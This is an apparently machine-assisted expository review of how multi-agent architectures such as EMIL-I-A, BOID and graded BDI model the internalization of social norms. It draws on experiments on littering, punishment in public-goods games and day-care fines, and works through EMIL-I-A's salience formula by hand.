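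Castelfranchi lists four reasons why an agent might drop a normative goal along the way, and each could apply to the student:

- Irrelevance: the student decides that the rule covers only people on the lease.
- Conflict with another norm: the student's grandmother serves a roast, and guests must eat what they are given.
- Material impossibility: the student is snowed in with nothing but tinned stew.
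- Conflict with another goal: the student wants a burger, and weighs this against the likelihood and size of the penalty, the importance of respecting norms, the unpleasant feelings that would follow, and any other consequences of breaking the rule.

External enforcement appears only in the last item, as one of several considerations. An agent that has internalized the norm no longer considers the penalty, but it can still drop the goal for any of the other reasons. So the student who eats the grandmother's roast may still have internalized the rule.

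Automated compliance skips most of this path. The full route runs from cue to belief, goal, decision, intention and action, whereas in a routine it is simply

condition → action

Castelfranchi notes that an unexpected event, such as an ambulance siren behind a driver waiting at a red light, can make the agent think about the norm again. Some norms, such as paying taxes, never become routine and always take some thought. Learning can also run in the opposite direction, since a child may start by copying others or responding to rewards and only later understand that there is a norm.

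### Obeying without sharing the purpose

An agent built this way never needs to know what a norm is for. Castelfranchi thinks that this is how norms are meant to work. A mother wants her child to brush their teeth every evening to prevent decay. The child is too young to understand decay, and brushes because the mother says so:

R-Goal *child brush* (BEL *child* (mother requires brushing))

The mother's goal is meant to prevent decay, but the child's goal doesn't include preventing it. Castelfranchi sees the same relation between governments and citizens, and distinguishes two meanings of "ought" to explain it. The technical "ought" is for what people must do to get something they want, as in "to open this door, you have to turn the key." The normative "ought" has no "in order to" attached. Parents teach it when they stop giving reasons and say that something is simply not allowed.

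On this view, whoever issues a norm wants a particular motive as well as a particular action. Suppose a pregnant passenger on a bus believes she has a right to a seat. A man who gets up out of pity, or because she offers him two dollars, gives her the seat without acknowledging that right. She owes him gratitude for a kindness, but not for respecting her right. According to Castelfranchi, agreement with the rule is also the wrong kind of motive, because an obligation still applies to people who disagree with it or refuse to comply.

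Nobody can understand the purpose of every rule in a large society, and people who judge each rule for themselves will tend to favour their own short-term interests. Castelfranchi therefore thinks some obedience without understanding is unavoidable, and hopes it rests on trust in institutions rather than fear. The drawback is what he calls alienation, in which people give up their own ability to evaluate the rule and may not notice.

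Many psychologists regard this kind of obedience as shallow. In self-determination theory, the most autonomous forms of regulation require people to accept the value of what they do, and Kelman's definition of internalization requires a fit with the person's own values. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked children whether a man should steal a medicine he cannot afford if his wife will die without it. Younger children tended to appeal to authority, saying for example that the police would catch him. Some older ones argued that a life matters more than the rule against stealing. Kohlberg placed blind obedience to authority at the lowest of his six stages of moral judgement, so the child who brushes because the mother says so would be at that stage.

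The experiment with the red traffic light on a screen gives Castelfranchi some support, because most participants followed a rule that had no purpose they could share. But it provides little evidence about whether they would keep following the rule for years. Some of the evidence that endorsed motives last longer comes from elite swimmers, who had chosen their sport and were not obeying a norm.

The two views also predict different behaviour when following a rule no longer serves its purpose. After mouth surgery, a child who understands why people brush their teeth can work out that brushing might do harm, while an obedient child needs a new instruction. At an empty junction, a driver who stops at red lights only for safety may drive on, while one who respects the rule itself will wait. Understanding makes compliance more intelligent but less uniform, and whether a society needs intelligence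 or uniformity depends on the norm.

It is possible to write down the psychologists' alternative in the same notation:

R-Goal *child brush* (BEL *child* (brushing prevents decay))

This goal would survive if the mother dropped the rule, so EMIL-I-A's designers would call it an internalized goal, one level deeper than obedience. Castelfranchi's ideal subject, who obeys only because a norm is a norm, is at the shallowest of the designers' three levels. The two rankings conflict because the designers measure how independent a goal has become of the norm, while Castelfranchi measures how well someone obeys it. Endorsement seems the better target for an agent that has to recognize when a rule no longer serves its purpose, but neither EMIL-A nor EMIL-I-A represents a norm's purpose as something the agent could endorse.

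### Where else could the motive come from?

In EMIL-A, every norm begins as a way of avoiding trouble. Sripada and Stich (2012, first published 2006) start from the opposite assumption in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*. They propose that people are born with two linked mechanisms. The acquisition mechanism detects signs that a norm prevails locally, works out its content and passes it to the implementation mechanism. It runs automatically, and people cannot switch it off, although it may shut down gradually after adolescence. The implementation mechanism stores the norm in a database, detects violations, and motivates people both to comply with the norm as an end in itself and to punish those who break it.

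Sripada and Stich cite a study of 15 small-scale societies in which much of the variation in adults' norms of fairness and cooperation was already present in nine-year-olds. Children also get angry at rule-breakers without being taught to. The strongest evidence for the motive to punish comes from economic games. Sripada and Stich describe an experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which 240 people played in groups of four. Each player received 20 units and could keep them or invest them, and every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four members. If everyone invested everything, each player ended up with 32 units, but a player who invested nothing while the others invested everything got 44. In one version of the game, players could then pay one unit to take three from another player.

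The groups changed after each of the six rounds and everyone stayed anonymous, so punishing someone could not benefit the punisher later. Yet 84.3% of players punished at least once, and 34.3% did so five times or more. These players might have been angry about losing money rather than about the breach of a norm. Sripada and Stich answer this objection by citing later experiments in which bystanders who had lost nothing also paid to punish. These results make a purely selfish explanation hard to defend, though they do not show that the motive is innate.

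They make a fairly modest claim about compliance. They think people have an intrinsic motive to follow norms *in addition to* their other motives, which can outweigh it. This fits the traffic-light experiment, in which only a minority would wait regardless of what others thought. The claim is also difficult to refute, because a person who breaks a norm may have had a stronger reason to.

This model differs most from EMIL-A in having no stage at which a person has acquired a norm but follows it only out of fear. Once a norm is in the database, the person is intrinsically motivated to follow it. This fits children, who according to Sripada and Stich learn some norms before they have seen anyone punished for breaking them, and so need not start by avoiding sanctions. It is a worse fit for the student, who knew the house rule perfectly from the first week but still ate burgers whenever the housemates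 were away. Under the model, either the rule had not yet reached the database or the intrinsic motive was there but too weak. Sripada and Stich leave open what the triggering cues are and how the mind stores norms. It might use general rules, as EMIL-A's board does, or a collection of vivid examples, such as stealing from a church collection plate. If it uses examples, the same person could judge the same action differently on different days, depending on which examples had recently come to mind.

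### Keeping duty and desire apart

Other designers have focused more on what happens when the motive to comply conflicts with another motive than on where it comes from. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) divides an agent into components for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Obligations are external motives, desires are internal ones, and intentions carry over from earlier decisions. Keeping obligations separate lets an agent represent a conflict, such as wanting to smoke in an office where smoking is forbidden, and also break the rule.

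Each component contains rules of the form "if *a*, then *w*". The agent starts with a set *E* of its observations. A rule can fire, adding *w* to *E*, if *a* is in *E* and the negation of *w* is not. If several rules can fire, the one with the lowest number goes first, and the numbers reflect the agent's priorities. Suppose the student is away for the weekend and sees a burger on a menu. The student has an obligation rule, "if I live in the house, then avoid meat", and a desire rule, "if there is a burger, then eat it". If obligations have the lower numbers, "avoid meat" enters *E* first. The student's beliefs then add "do not eat the burger", which blocks the desire rule. If desires have the lower numbers, "eat it" enters first and blocks the obligation rule.

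Broersen and colleagues always put beliefs first, because an agent whose desires override its beliefs engages in wishful thinking. Obligations, intentions and desires can then be ranked in six possible orders. They call an agent "social" if its obligations override its desires and "selfish" if its desires override its obligations. An agent is stable if its intentions override both. If it has planned to go to the cinema, it goes even though it is obliged to visit its mother, unless it reconsiders the plan. Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, likewise define an agent's type by how it resolves conflicts when merging the four components into goals.

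A social BOID agent avoids meat even when no housemate is around, and would stop avoiding it if someone deleted the obligation rule. It therefore behaves like an agent with an internalized normative goal. But it has behaved this way ever since the programmer chose the order of its components, and in the basic agent types that order applies to whole components, so the agent cannot respect the rule about meat while following the rule about smoking only to avoid fines. BOID can represent a dutiful agent, but not one that internalizes a particular norm. *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) presents a more recent version that makes explicit how an agent adopts future goals, ranks them and forms intentions.

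In *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance* (2010), Criado, Argente and colleagues tried to make the treatment of norms more flexible. They criticize BOID because it handles only obligations, which a programmer has to write in beforehand, and EMIL because its agents obey every norm they recognize without considering their own motives. The second criticism applies to some of the EMIL simulations but not to the full design of EMIL-A, which has separate modules for adopting a norm and deciding whether to comply. Cecconi and colleagues, for instance, built only the recognition module for their simulation and let it drive the agents' decisions.

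Their own agents are graded, meaning that beliefs, desires and intentions come in degrees from 0 to 1. An agent can both desire and reject the same thing, provided that the two degrees add up to no more than 1. If the student rejects eating meat to degree 0.6, they can desire it to degree 0.4 at most. The design borrows from Sripada and Stich the division between acquiring norms and putting them into practice, but leaves out detecting and punishing violations. It handles a norm in three steps:

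- The acquisition part stores norms that seem to be in force, each with a degree. A norm specifies whether something is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, when this starts and stops applying, and what sanctions and rewards go with it.
- The compliance part looks at the norms that apply at the moment and decides which to follow. It treats norms, beliefs and desires as points in a network, with positive links between those that support each other and negative links between those that clash. It then sorts the points into accepted and rejected so as to satisfy the strongest links.
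- Rules that Criado and colleagues call "norm internalization" turn the accepted norms into desires, which can influence the agent's plans.

The network is closer to what Ryan and Deci mean by integration than anything in EMIL-A is, because whether the agent accepts a norm depends on how well it fits with the rest of the agent's mind. Calling the process "internalization" is more misleading, because the agent also weighs sanctions and rewards when deciding whether complying is worthwhile. A student can therefore acquire a "desire" to avoid meat because five pounds are at stake. Aronfreed's definition requires independence from external outcomes, so by that definition the student has not yet internalized the norm.

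### What the architectures leave out

Also in 2010, a researcher on the project that produced EMIL-A compared BOID with findings from sociology and psychology on how people acquire norms. BOID matched the old theories of Durkheim and Freud, who both divided the person into a selfish part and a part that society puts there. BOID repeats this division with its desires and obligations. In terms of self-determination theory, such an agent gets no further than introjection, because it takes in norms but never makes them its own.

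BOID agents have no guilt or wounded self-esteem, so introjection does not describe them perfectly either. The comparison is more useful for showing two opposite ideas of autonomy. BOID's designers consider an agent autonomous because its norms stay separate from its desires, which allows it to break them. For Ryan and Deci, people become more autonomous as they integrate a norm into what they value. The 2010 review proposed connecting the two ideas by moving a norm from the obligations component to the desires component as it became more salient to the agent. EMIL-I-A makes a smaller change of this kind because it cuts only the goal's link with enforcement.

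The review's other criticisms are harder to fix. BOID agents cannot generate new obligations, a limitation that EMIL-A's recognition module addresses. They also have no childhood, no emotions and no sense of identity, and most of this is true of EMIL-A as well. Piaget thought children come to see rules as agreements only after they learn to take another person's point of view, often while playing with other children. A program that starts with a fully developed mind and then adds norms cannot reproduce this change.

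Later work has filled some of the gaps. In *Introducing norms in the reasoning cycle of emotional aware Jason agents*, Pérez, Argente and colleagues (2022) add norms to agents that already take emotions into account and run on Jason, a platform for programming BDI agents. They argue that simulating human behaviour adequately requires both norms and emotions. But in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) still found no solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms, so designers had no agreed account of these processes to copy.

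The table compares the designs by the three levels of internalization. A design may be able to represent an agent at a level but not show how the agent got there.

| Design | Internalized normative goal | Internalized goal | Automated compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi's theory | Yes, as the ideal form of obedience | The notation can express it, but it no longer counts as obedience | Yes, as a shortcut that the agent can interrupt |
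| EMIL-A | No, because adoption depends on expected enforcement | No | The design leaves room for it |
| EMIL-I-A | Yes, and the agent gets there by itself | Not yet | Partly: the agent stops deliberating but keeps the goal |
| Sripada and Stich's mechanisms | Yes, for every norm in the database from the start | No, because the motive stays attached to the norm | Not modelled |
| BOID | Yes, but as a fixed trait covering all norms | Only if the programmer writes it in as a desire | No, because the agent always works through its rules |
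| Graded BDI | Partly: norms become desires, but sanctions can be the reason | No separate way to represent it | Not modelled |

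## What leads an agent to internalize one norm and not another?

An agent design can include internalized norms without explaining why an agent internalizes one norm and not another. Suppose the student's shared house also requires everyone to label their food, with the same five-pound charge for lapses. After a year, the student may avoid meat everywhere but label food only when a housemate is likely to check. Andrighetto and colleagues suggest five factors that could explain such a difference: consistency with what the agent already believes and wants, an unexpected benefit from complying, urgency, saved calculation, and norm salience. They call these preliminary hypotheses and do not claim the list is complete. EMIL-I-A uses only saved calculation and salience.

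### Norms that fit and norms that pay

An agent should more readily internalize a norm that agrees with its beliefs, goals and previously internalized norms. This favours the rule against meat over the rule about labels for a student who already worries about animals. Consistency also matters after the agent accepts the norm, because an agent that wants to remain consistent will monitor its own behaviour and correct lapses.

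Andrighetto and colleagues illustrate this with campaigns against smoking. Researchers disagree about how well warnings such as "Smoking kills" work. One possible weakness is hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give delayed consequences much less weight than immediate ones. In a common version of the formula, a harm of size *A* that is *D* years away has a weight of

*A* / (1 + *kD*)

where a larger *k* describes a more impatient person. If *k* is 0.5, an illness 30 years away has a sixteenth of the weight it would have today. Andrighetto and colleagues think that campaigns do better when they appeal to norms of healthy living that people already accept. The comparison does not isolate consistency very well, since many benefits of healthy living are delayed too. But someone who is already trying to live healthily has a motive that a new norm can draw on immediately.

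An agent can use consistency to select norms only if it records which of its beliefs, goals and norms support each other and which conflict. The graded BDI design has a network that records this, while EMIL-A's normative board only ranks norms by salience. Consistency with earlier norms also cannot explain how an agent internalizes its first norm. The need for consistency may prevent internalization where many norms conflict. Andrighetto and colleagues ask whether people in such societies will internalize norms only weakly and unevenly.

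Following a norm can also turn out to serve a goal the agent already had, as with the smoker who gives up and finds that food tastes better. Andrighetto and colleagues call this the self-enhancing effect of compliance. If the student discovers that lentils leave more money for the cinema, the goal becomes

R-Goal *student avoid-meat* (BEL *student* (avoiding meat saves money))

The goal is internalized because it no longer depends on the house rule. A program can internalize a goal this way only if it has goals besides obeying norms, notices the effects of complying and attributes them to the right action. It must also comply long enough to notice those effects, so external enforcement can help at the start. People who repeatedly try and fail may instead lose self-esteem, which Andrighetto and colleagues expect to weaken later attempts.

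This mechanism favours norms that benefit the people who follow them. It is less likely to explain why people internalize a norm of paying taxes, because taxpayers pay mostly for other people's benefit and may never discover a personal advantage.

### Norms that save thinking

An agent that often faces the same problem and has little time to decide needs a ready answer, which a norm can provide. A driver who sees a light turn red a few metres ahead has no time to work out the odds of a fine. Andrighetto and colleagues therefore expect agents to internalize norms that settle frequent and urgent problems. The experiment in which people responded to coloured buildings by phone or bicycle partly supports this, because participants in a hurry often fell back on old answers. But they had practised those answers for six days, so the experiment does not show that urgency makes people learn a routine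 faster.

An agent that keeps reaching the same decision, like the driver at red lights, can save effort by no longer calculating, even when it has plenty of time. This works only if the agent counts how often it has reached that decision and if thinking takes effort.

The same mechanism can automate violations. A driver who decides every night that an unwatched red light is not worth stopping for will eventually drive through it without thinking. In the 2015 account of EMIL-I-A, the automatic choice may likewise be to comply with a norm or to break it. Repetition alone therefore cannot explain why agents internalize norms, and EMIL-I-A also requires the norm to be highly salient. Saving time or effort also does not give the agent a new reason to comply if the routine fails.

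### Norms that seem important

Norm salience is an agent's estimate of how active and important a norm is in its group. Andrighetto and colleagues list cues that raise it: how many people comply, how often and how severely others punish violators, how much effort goes into teaching the norm, and the quality of supporting services, such as clear road signs. Salience also depends on how closely the norm is tied to the agent's own beliefs, goals and values. It falls when violations go unpunished or when nothing activates the normative belief for some time. In the student's house, meat comes up at every meal, but hardly anyone mentions labels.

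Andrighetto and colleagues expect higher salience to make internalization both more likely and deeper, though it is not obvious why. If other people care about a norm, a calculating agent has good reason to expect penalties and therefore to comply, but that does not explain why the agent would stop caring about the penalties.

The table matches each factor with the level of internalization it should produce. Andrighetto and colleagues do not specify a level for consistency or urgency, so those two entries are inferences from how the factors work.

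| Factor | Expected level | What the agent must represent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Internalized normative goal if the norm fits other norms; internalized goal if it serves the agent's other goals | Which beliefs, goals and norms support each other or conflict |
| Benefit to the agent's own goals | Internalized goal | The effects of complying and the goals they serve |
| Urgency | Automated compliance | How often the situation arises and how much time it leaves |
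| Saved calculation | Automated compliance | How often it has reached the same decision, and the cost of deciding |
| Norm salience | Any level, and a deeper one as salience rises | A running estimate of the norm's importance in the group |

### The littering studies

Much of the psychological evidence for salience comes from *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990), which distinguishes descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what most people approve or disapprove of). A descriptive norm alone would be a shared habit rather than a social norm in the sense used here. Cialdini and colleagues argue that either kind affects behaviour mainly when people are paying attention to it.

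They tested this on 139 people who returned to their cars in a hospital garage and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin nearby. The garage was either clean or full of litter, and some people had just seen a stranger drop a handbill on the floor. When the garage was littered, 54% of those who saw this dropped their own handbill, compared with 32% of those who did not. When it was clean, the figures were 6% and 14%. Simple imitation would have increased littering in both conditions. Neither effect was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was.

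A larger study gave clearer results. Among 484 residents of a women's dormitory who found a flier in their mailbox, 10.7% dropped it when the floor was clean and 26.7% when there was litter everywhere. When the only litter was a conspicuous piece of watermelon rind, 3.6% dropped the flier. Cialdini and colleagues think the rind drew attention to how clean the floor otherwise was.

The next study added a sign of disapproval, an idea that came from an accident. On a windy day during the garage study, the litter blew into a neat line against a wall, as if someone had swept it up, and almost nobody added to it. The researchers later swept the litter into piles themselves. People who saw a stranger drop a handbill then littered less than those who didn't (18% compared with 29%). When the litter was scattered, those who saw the stranger littered more (45% compared with 33%).

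In the last study, visitors to a library found one of five handbills on their cars. When the handbill asked them not to litter, 10% dropped it. The share rose to 15% for a handbill about recycling, 18% for turning off lights, 22% for voting and 25% for visiting an art museum. People littered more when the message was less closely related to the norm against littering.

Later work supports the general idea better than it supports the effect of the watermelon rind. A second paper called *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini, 2000) reported three more experiments with 552 adults, in which people followed the norm against littering only when something had focused their attention on it. Bergquist and colleagues repeated some of the littering work in 2021 and again found that the state of the surroundings mattered, but in their study even one piece of litter could lead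 people to drop more.

All of this evidence concerns compliance. In 1990, the researchers recorded one act per person, often seconds after the prompt, and did not check whether readers of the handbill littered less a week later. The need for a prompt also raises a difficulty for theories of internalization. Many adults would presumably say they had internalized a norm against littering, yet they followed it only when something drew their attention to it. Either fewer people have internalized the norm than one might think, or an internalized norm still needs a cue to activate it.

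Salience also means something slightly different in these studies and in EMIL-I-A. A handbill makes someone think of a norm for a few seconds, whereas an EMIL-I-A agent estimates over many interactions how much its group cares about the norm. Most visitors to the library already knew that people disapprove of littering, so the handbill probably drew their attention to the norm without changing their estimate of how much others care. EMIL-I-A's designers took the weights for their salience cues from the littering research, which supports those weights only by analogy.

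### Penalties with and without a message

Punishment, as the term is used here, is a penalty imposed on a violator without any message about a norm, so the violator has to work out what it was for. A sanction adds the message that the violator broke a norm. If the housemates silently take five pounds from the student's jar, the student might blame the burger, the smell of frying or somebody's bad mood. If they also say that nobody in the house may eat meat, the student acquires the main normative belief. An internalized normative goal depends on this belief, so a student who never forms it can learn to avoid losing money but has no norm to internalize.

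Castelfranchi regards penalties mainly as messages that the violation was seen, that others disapprove, and that the violator's reputation is in danger. Paradoxically, people use sanctions to teach each other to obey norms for reasons *other* than avoiding sanctions. To have this effect, the message needs to be impersonal. A police officer's uniform, for example, shows that the officer is enforcing a rule that applies to everyone, not pursuing a private quarrel. Even a clear and impersonal sanction can fail, because the violator also learns from it exactly what to hide next time.

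*Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013) compared punishments, messages and sanctions in an experiment with 144 students in Valencia. The students played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, they received 20 units of money and decided how much to put into a common fund. Contributions helped the group, but each student earned more by keeping the money. In the first ten and last ten rounds, this was the students' only decision.

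In rounds 11 to 20, students in twelve groups could pay one unit to take three from another member. Students in another twelve could send a free message saying how much one should contribute, with one of three reasons: that everyone would be better off, that it was the right thing to do, or that there would otherwise be consequences. Students in the remaining twelve could do both. The table gives the average contributions.

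| Available in rounds 11–20 | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment only | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Messages only | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Both (sanctions) | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

Students who could only punish did so more than five times as often as students who could also send messages. Over rounds 11 to 20, groups with both options earned 31% more than groups that could only punish. Groups that could only send messages kept pace with the groups that had both options until round 15, then fell behind. People apparently learned what to do from the messages and kept doing it because they could be punished. The messages may also have worked partly by helping people coordinate, since they named a specific amount. The most common reason given in the groups with both options was that everyone would be better off, which appeals more to shared advantage than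 to duty.

Rounds 21 to 30 come closest to a test of internalization, because students could no longer punish or send messages. The sanction groups kept their contributions at 63% of the level in rounds 16 to 20, the message groups at 51% and the punishment groups at 35%. One would expect this order if messages promote internalization. But contributions fell in all three conditions, and the sanction groups ended only slightly above where they had started. The students also kept the same partners, so some may have contributed only as long as they expected the others to, and group averages don't show who would have continued regardless.

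*Punish and Voice* also reproduces the overall pattern with simulated agents. In every round, these agents choose by combining what pays best with how salient the norm is, without needing to internalize it. But after round 20, people's contributions declined more slowly than the simulated agents' did. Andrighetto and colleagues suggest that people were trying to resist the decline. Some may have internalized the norm, but people who merely hoped to persuade their partners to keep contributing would have behaved the same way.

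Adding penalties to communication does not always make cooperation last longer. *Punish and Voice* cites an experiment by Janssen and colleagues in which cooperation lasted longer after communication alone than after communication with punishment. Their participants could talk much more freely than the students in Valencia and could decide whether to have fines and how large they should be.

### When a penalty weakens the motive

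A penalty can also make people less willing to comply. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes arrived late, forcing a teacher to stay behind. According to a 1998 draft, they recorded late arrivals for four weeks and then introduced a fine for twelve weeks. The number of late parents rose significantly and did not fall after the fine ended.

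If parents had only compared costs, they should have come late less often under the fine and returned to their old behaviour once it ended. Instead, the fine had a more lasting effect. Parents may have stopped feeling obliged to the teacher once they could pay for the extra time, or they may have learned from the modest fine that the centre did not consider lateness very serious. The first explanation involves a loss of inner motivation, while the second requires only a change of belief. Counting late parents is not enough to tell which is correct.

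In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives often displaced altruism, ethical norms and other inner motives, as in the day-care study. Less often, incentives strengthened these motives. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes identify several ways this displacement can happen. For example, an incentive can threaten the sense of autonomy of people who dislike being controlled, and it can affect how people learn new preferences. The effect on learning matters most for internalization because it could influence what people want long after the incentive ends.

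Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* offers an explanation based on reputation and self-respect. Rewards and punishments create doubt about why someone behaved well. When there is no fine for lateness, a parent who arrives on time can take this as a sign of being considerate, and so can the teacher. Once there is a fine, punctuality is weaker evidence, so parents who valued that evidence have less reason to be punctual.

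These findings are compatible with the benefits of sanctions in Valencia. Contributions there were already declining before round 11, so a penalty probably had little inner motivation to displace, and the messages gave people information they lacked. The Israeli parents already knew when the centre closed, and many came on time without a fine. A penalty should help most when people do not yet know the norm or doubt that others care about it. It should do the most harm when people already comply for their own reasons and the penalty looks like a price or an attempt to control them.

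Punishers' motives also matter. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) paid bystanders to punish selfish players, and the punished players then contributed less to others. Alam and Rai argue that payment makes punishment a poorer signal of social norms, because the punisher may only want the money. This supports Castelfranchi's view that a penalty has to look like the enforcement of a rule.

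When a French city began to fine parents for picking up their children late, lateness did not increase as it had in Israel. The city involved parents in planning the scheme and presented lateness as a burden on staff more than as a financial cost. The fine also rose with the parents' income and the length of the delay, and the city could exclude children as a last resort. The message may have kept the fine from displacing the norm, but the threat of exclusion may also have done so.

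### What emotions and autonomy would add

EMIL-I-A's designers name emotions and self-determination as further factors but model neither. *The Emotions in the Internalization and the Emergence of Social Norms* distinguishes three approaches to emotions: norms shape what people are disposed to feel, emotions help maintain existing norms, and emotions help new norms emerge. Castelfranchi adds that each message in a penalty comes with its own feeling, such as the embarrassment of having been seen or the discomfort of being blamed. For an EMIL-I-A agent, a reproach is only information that a norm matters. A designer therefore cannot use EMIL-I-A to find out whether shaming people helps them internalize a norm or makes them resent it.

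Self-determination concerns whether people experience a norm as their own choice. van Rugge (2021) combines self-determination theory with research on social identity and argues that autonomy is central to keeping up a behaviour without surveillance or incentives. On this account, people continue because the behaviour is meaningful to them and has become part of their identity.

When EMIL-I-A agents see or receive punishment, their estimate of the norm's salience rises, which brings them closer to internalizing it. They have no sense of autonomy for a penalty to threaten, so the model leaves out displacement, in which a penalty weakens the internal motivation to comply. A simulation with these agents would not have shown that the Israeli day-care centres' fine might increase lateness.

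## How can a program decide when to internalize a norm and when to drop it?

To use salience and saved calculation in a program, a designer has to turn them into numbers and set thresholds. *Self-Policing Through Norm Internalization* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent, EMIL-I-A, that estimates each norm's salience on a scale from 0 to 1 and counts how many times in a row it has made the same decision about complying. It internalizes a norm when the salience is 1 and the count has reached ten.

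### How the agent estimates salience

When an agent first recognises a norm, it sets the norm's salience to 0.5. After each time step, it adjusts the salience based on its own behaviour and what it has observed among its neighbours, the agents it is directly linked to. Suppose the student who moved into the meat-free house is an EMIL-I-A agent with ten housemates as neighbours. The table lists the cues and their weights.

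| Cue | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Own act (*C*) | +0.99 or −0.99 | The student goes without meat, or eats it |
| Observed compliance (*O*) | +0.33 | A housemate goes without meat |
| Unpunished violator (*N*) | −0.66 | A housemate eats meat and pays nothing |
| Punishment (*P*) | +0.33 | Someone silently takes five pounds from a violator |
| Sanction (*S*) | +0.99 | Someone takes five pounds and says that the house forbids meat |
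| Norm invocation (*E*) | +0.99 | Someone says that one must not eat meat |

Punishments and sanctions count whether the student sees, imposes or receives them, so a student who sanctions a housemate also comes to see the rule as more important. Andrighetto and Villatoro, in *The Normative Power of Sanction. A Simulation Model*, explain that cues weigh more when they explicitly mention the norm. A fine that doesn't mention the norm therefore counts for no more than one housemate's compliance.

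A reminder has the same weight as a sanction, 0.99, but adds less to a norm's salience. A violator who only hears a reminder still counts as unpunished, which subtracts 0.66 and leaves a net gain of 0.33. This fits the simulated version of the Valencia experiment, in which Andrighetto and colleagues found that salience fell quickly when agents could send messages but not punish.

Villatoro and colleagues cite the Valencia work as a further check on the weights they took from the littering studies, but many sets of weights might reproduce the overall pattern of people's contributions. The weight on the agent's own act has the least support, because the littering studies could not show whether complying with a norm makes people think it more important.

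The agent combines the cues as follows:

new salience = old salience + (*C* + 0.33*O* − 0.66*N* + 0.33*P* + 0.99*S* + 0.99*E*) / (*α* × *φ*)

Here *C* is +0.99 or −0.99, the other capital letters are the number of times each cue occurred, *α* is the number of neighbours, and *φ* is a constant that scales the result. The program also needs a cap, which the 2010 version has, to keep salience between 0 and 1. Villatoro and colleagues say that *φ* does this, but no constant can do it alone, because repeated increases will eventually take salience past 1, however small they are.

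### One update by hand

On the student's first day, seven housemates go without meat and three eat it. One of the three receives a sanction, and the other two face no consequences. Nobody else mentions the rule. Salience starts at 0.5, and *φ* is 1 for simplicity. A larger *φ* would make every change in salience smaller by the same factor.

| | Student complies | Student violates |
|---|---|---|
| Own act | +0.99 | −0.99 |
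| Seven compliant housemates | +2.31 | +2.31 |
| Two unpunished violators | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| One sanction | +0.99 | +0.99 |
| Total | 2.97 | 0.99 |
| Total divided by ten neighbours | 0.297 | 0.099 |
| New salience | 0.797 | 0.599 |

If the student complies, their own act accounts for a third of the increase in salience. If the student eats meat, salience rises only a third as much. It still rises because the housemates' behaviour outweighs the student's.

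This calculation treats the cues as counts. Villatoro and colleagues call them "registered occurrences" when explaining the formula, but their table of weights defines every cue except the agent's own act as a proportion, such as the share of neighbours who comply. If every count is divided by ten, the housemates' behaviour adds only 0.198 before the final division. Salience then rises to about 0.62 if the student complies and falls to about 0.42 if not, and the student's own act accounts for five-sixths of the increase. The choice between counts and proportions therefore determines whether a student who eats meat in a mostly compliant house comes to see the rule as more or less important.

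Counts seem the more likely reading, because the formula already divides by the number of neighbours and Andrighetto and Villatoro multiply the weights by *n*.

### When the agent stops calculating

Before internalizing a norm, the agent estimates its chance of being penalized for a violation, using its own experience and what it sees happen to others. In the simulations, it violates the norm if the estimate is 30% or lower and otherwise complies. On the student's first day, one of three violators was penalized, so an estimate based only on that day would be 33%, and the student would comply.

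Salience does not affect this decision. A student who rates the rule's salience at 0.95 but expects to pay only 20% of the time will eat the burger. This is hard to reconcile with Villatoro and colleagues' remark that agents with highly salient norms are less inclined to violate them when enforcement suddenly weakens. Under the stated rule, high salience has this effect only after the agent has internalized the norm.

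A related model, from *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2011), fits the remark better. It gives each agent a self-interested drive and a normative drive, which together determine how likely the agent is to cooperate. The normative drive grows with salience, so a norm with salience 0.95 influences the agent more than one with salience 0.5. But the agent never stops taking penalties into account, so it never internalizes the norm in Aronfreed's sense.

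In EMIL-I-A, the change is sudden. The agent internalizes the norm as soon as both conditions hold:

- The norm's salience equals 1.
- The agent has calculated whether to comply at least ten times in a row and reached the same decision each time. A different decision resets the count.

The agent then complies without calculating. It can internalize only one of the competing norms for each type of situation, for example a wave, a handshake or a kiss for greeting people.

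The repetition condition does not specify which decision the agent has to repeat. Suppose nine housemates avoid meat and one eats it without being penalized. The student sees no risk of a penalty and eats meat every day. With counts and *φ* at 1, salience still rises by 0.132 a day and reaches 1 on the fourth day. The student meets both conditions and becomes a vegetarian after deciding ten times to eat meat.

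People who live among committed vegetarians sometimes join them, but avoiding repeated calculation cannot explain this student's conversion, because the calculation favored meat every time. Villatoro and colleagues say that repetition can make either complying or violating automatic, yet in their program an agent that has internalized a norm performs the compliant action. Counting only decisions to comply would fix the problem.

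Andrighetto and colleagues' 2010 version has the same two conditions but leaves both thresholds unspecified. Its list of cues is more detailed. Unlike the 2015 list, it counts punishments and messages from others only if they come from "consistent" agents, which means that an agent that punishes must itself have cooperated. A housemate who collected fines but also ate meat would not affect the student's estimate.

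The 2010 paper also defines the perceived risk of punishment as the number of unpunished violators divided by the number of all violators. This looks like a mistake, because the perceived risk would rise as more violators went unpunished. The numerator should presumably be the number of punished violators.

### Can fear turn itself into internalization?

The salience condition should prevent an agent from internalizing a norm merely because it has often complied out of fear. But each act of compliance also raises salience, so the two conditions are not independent. With ten neighbours and *φ* at 1, each act adds 0.099, so ten in a row add 0.99, almost the whole scale.

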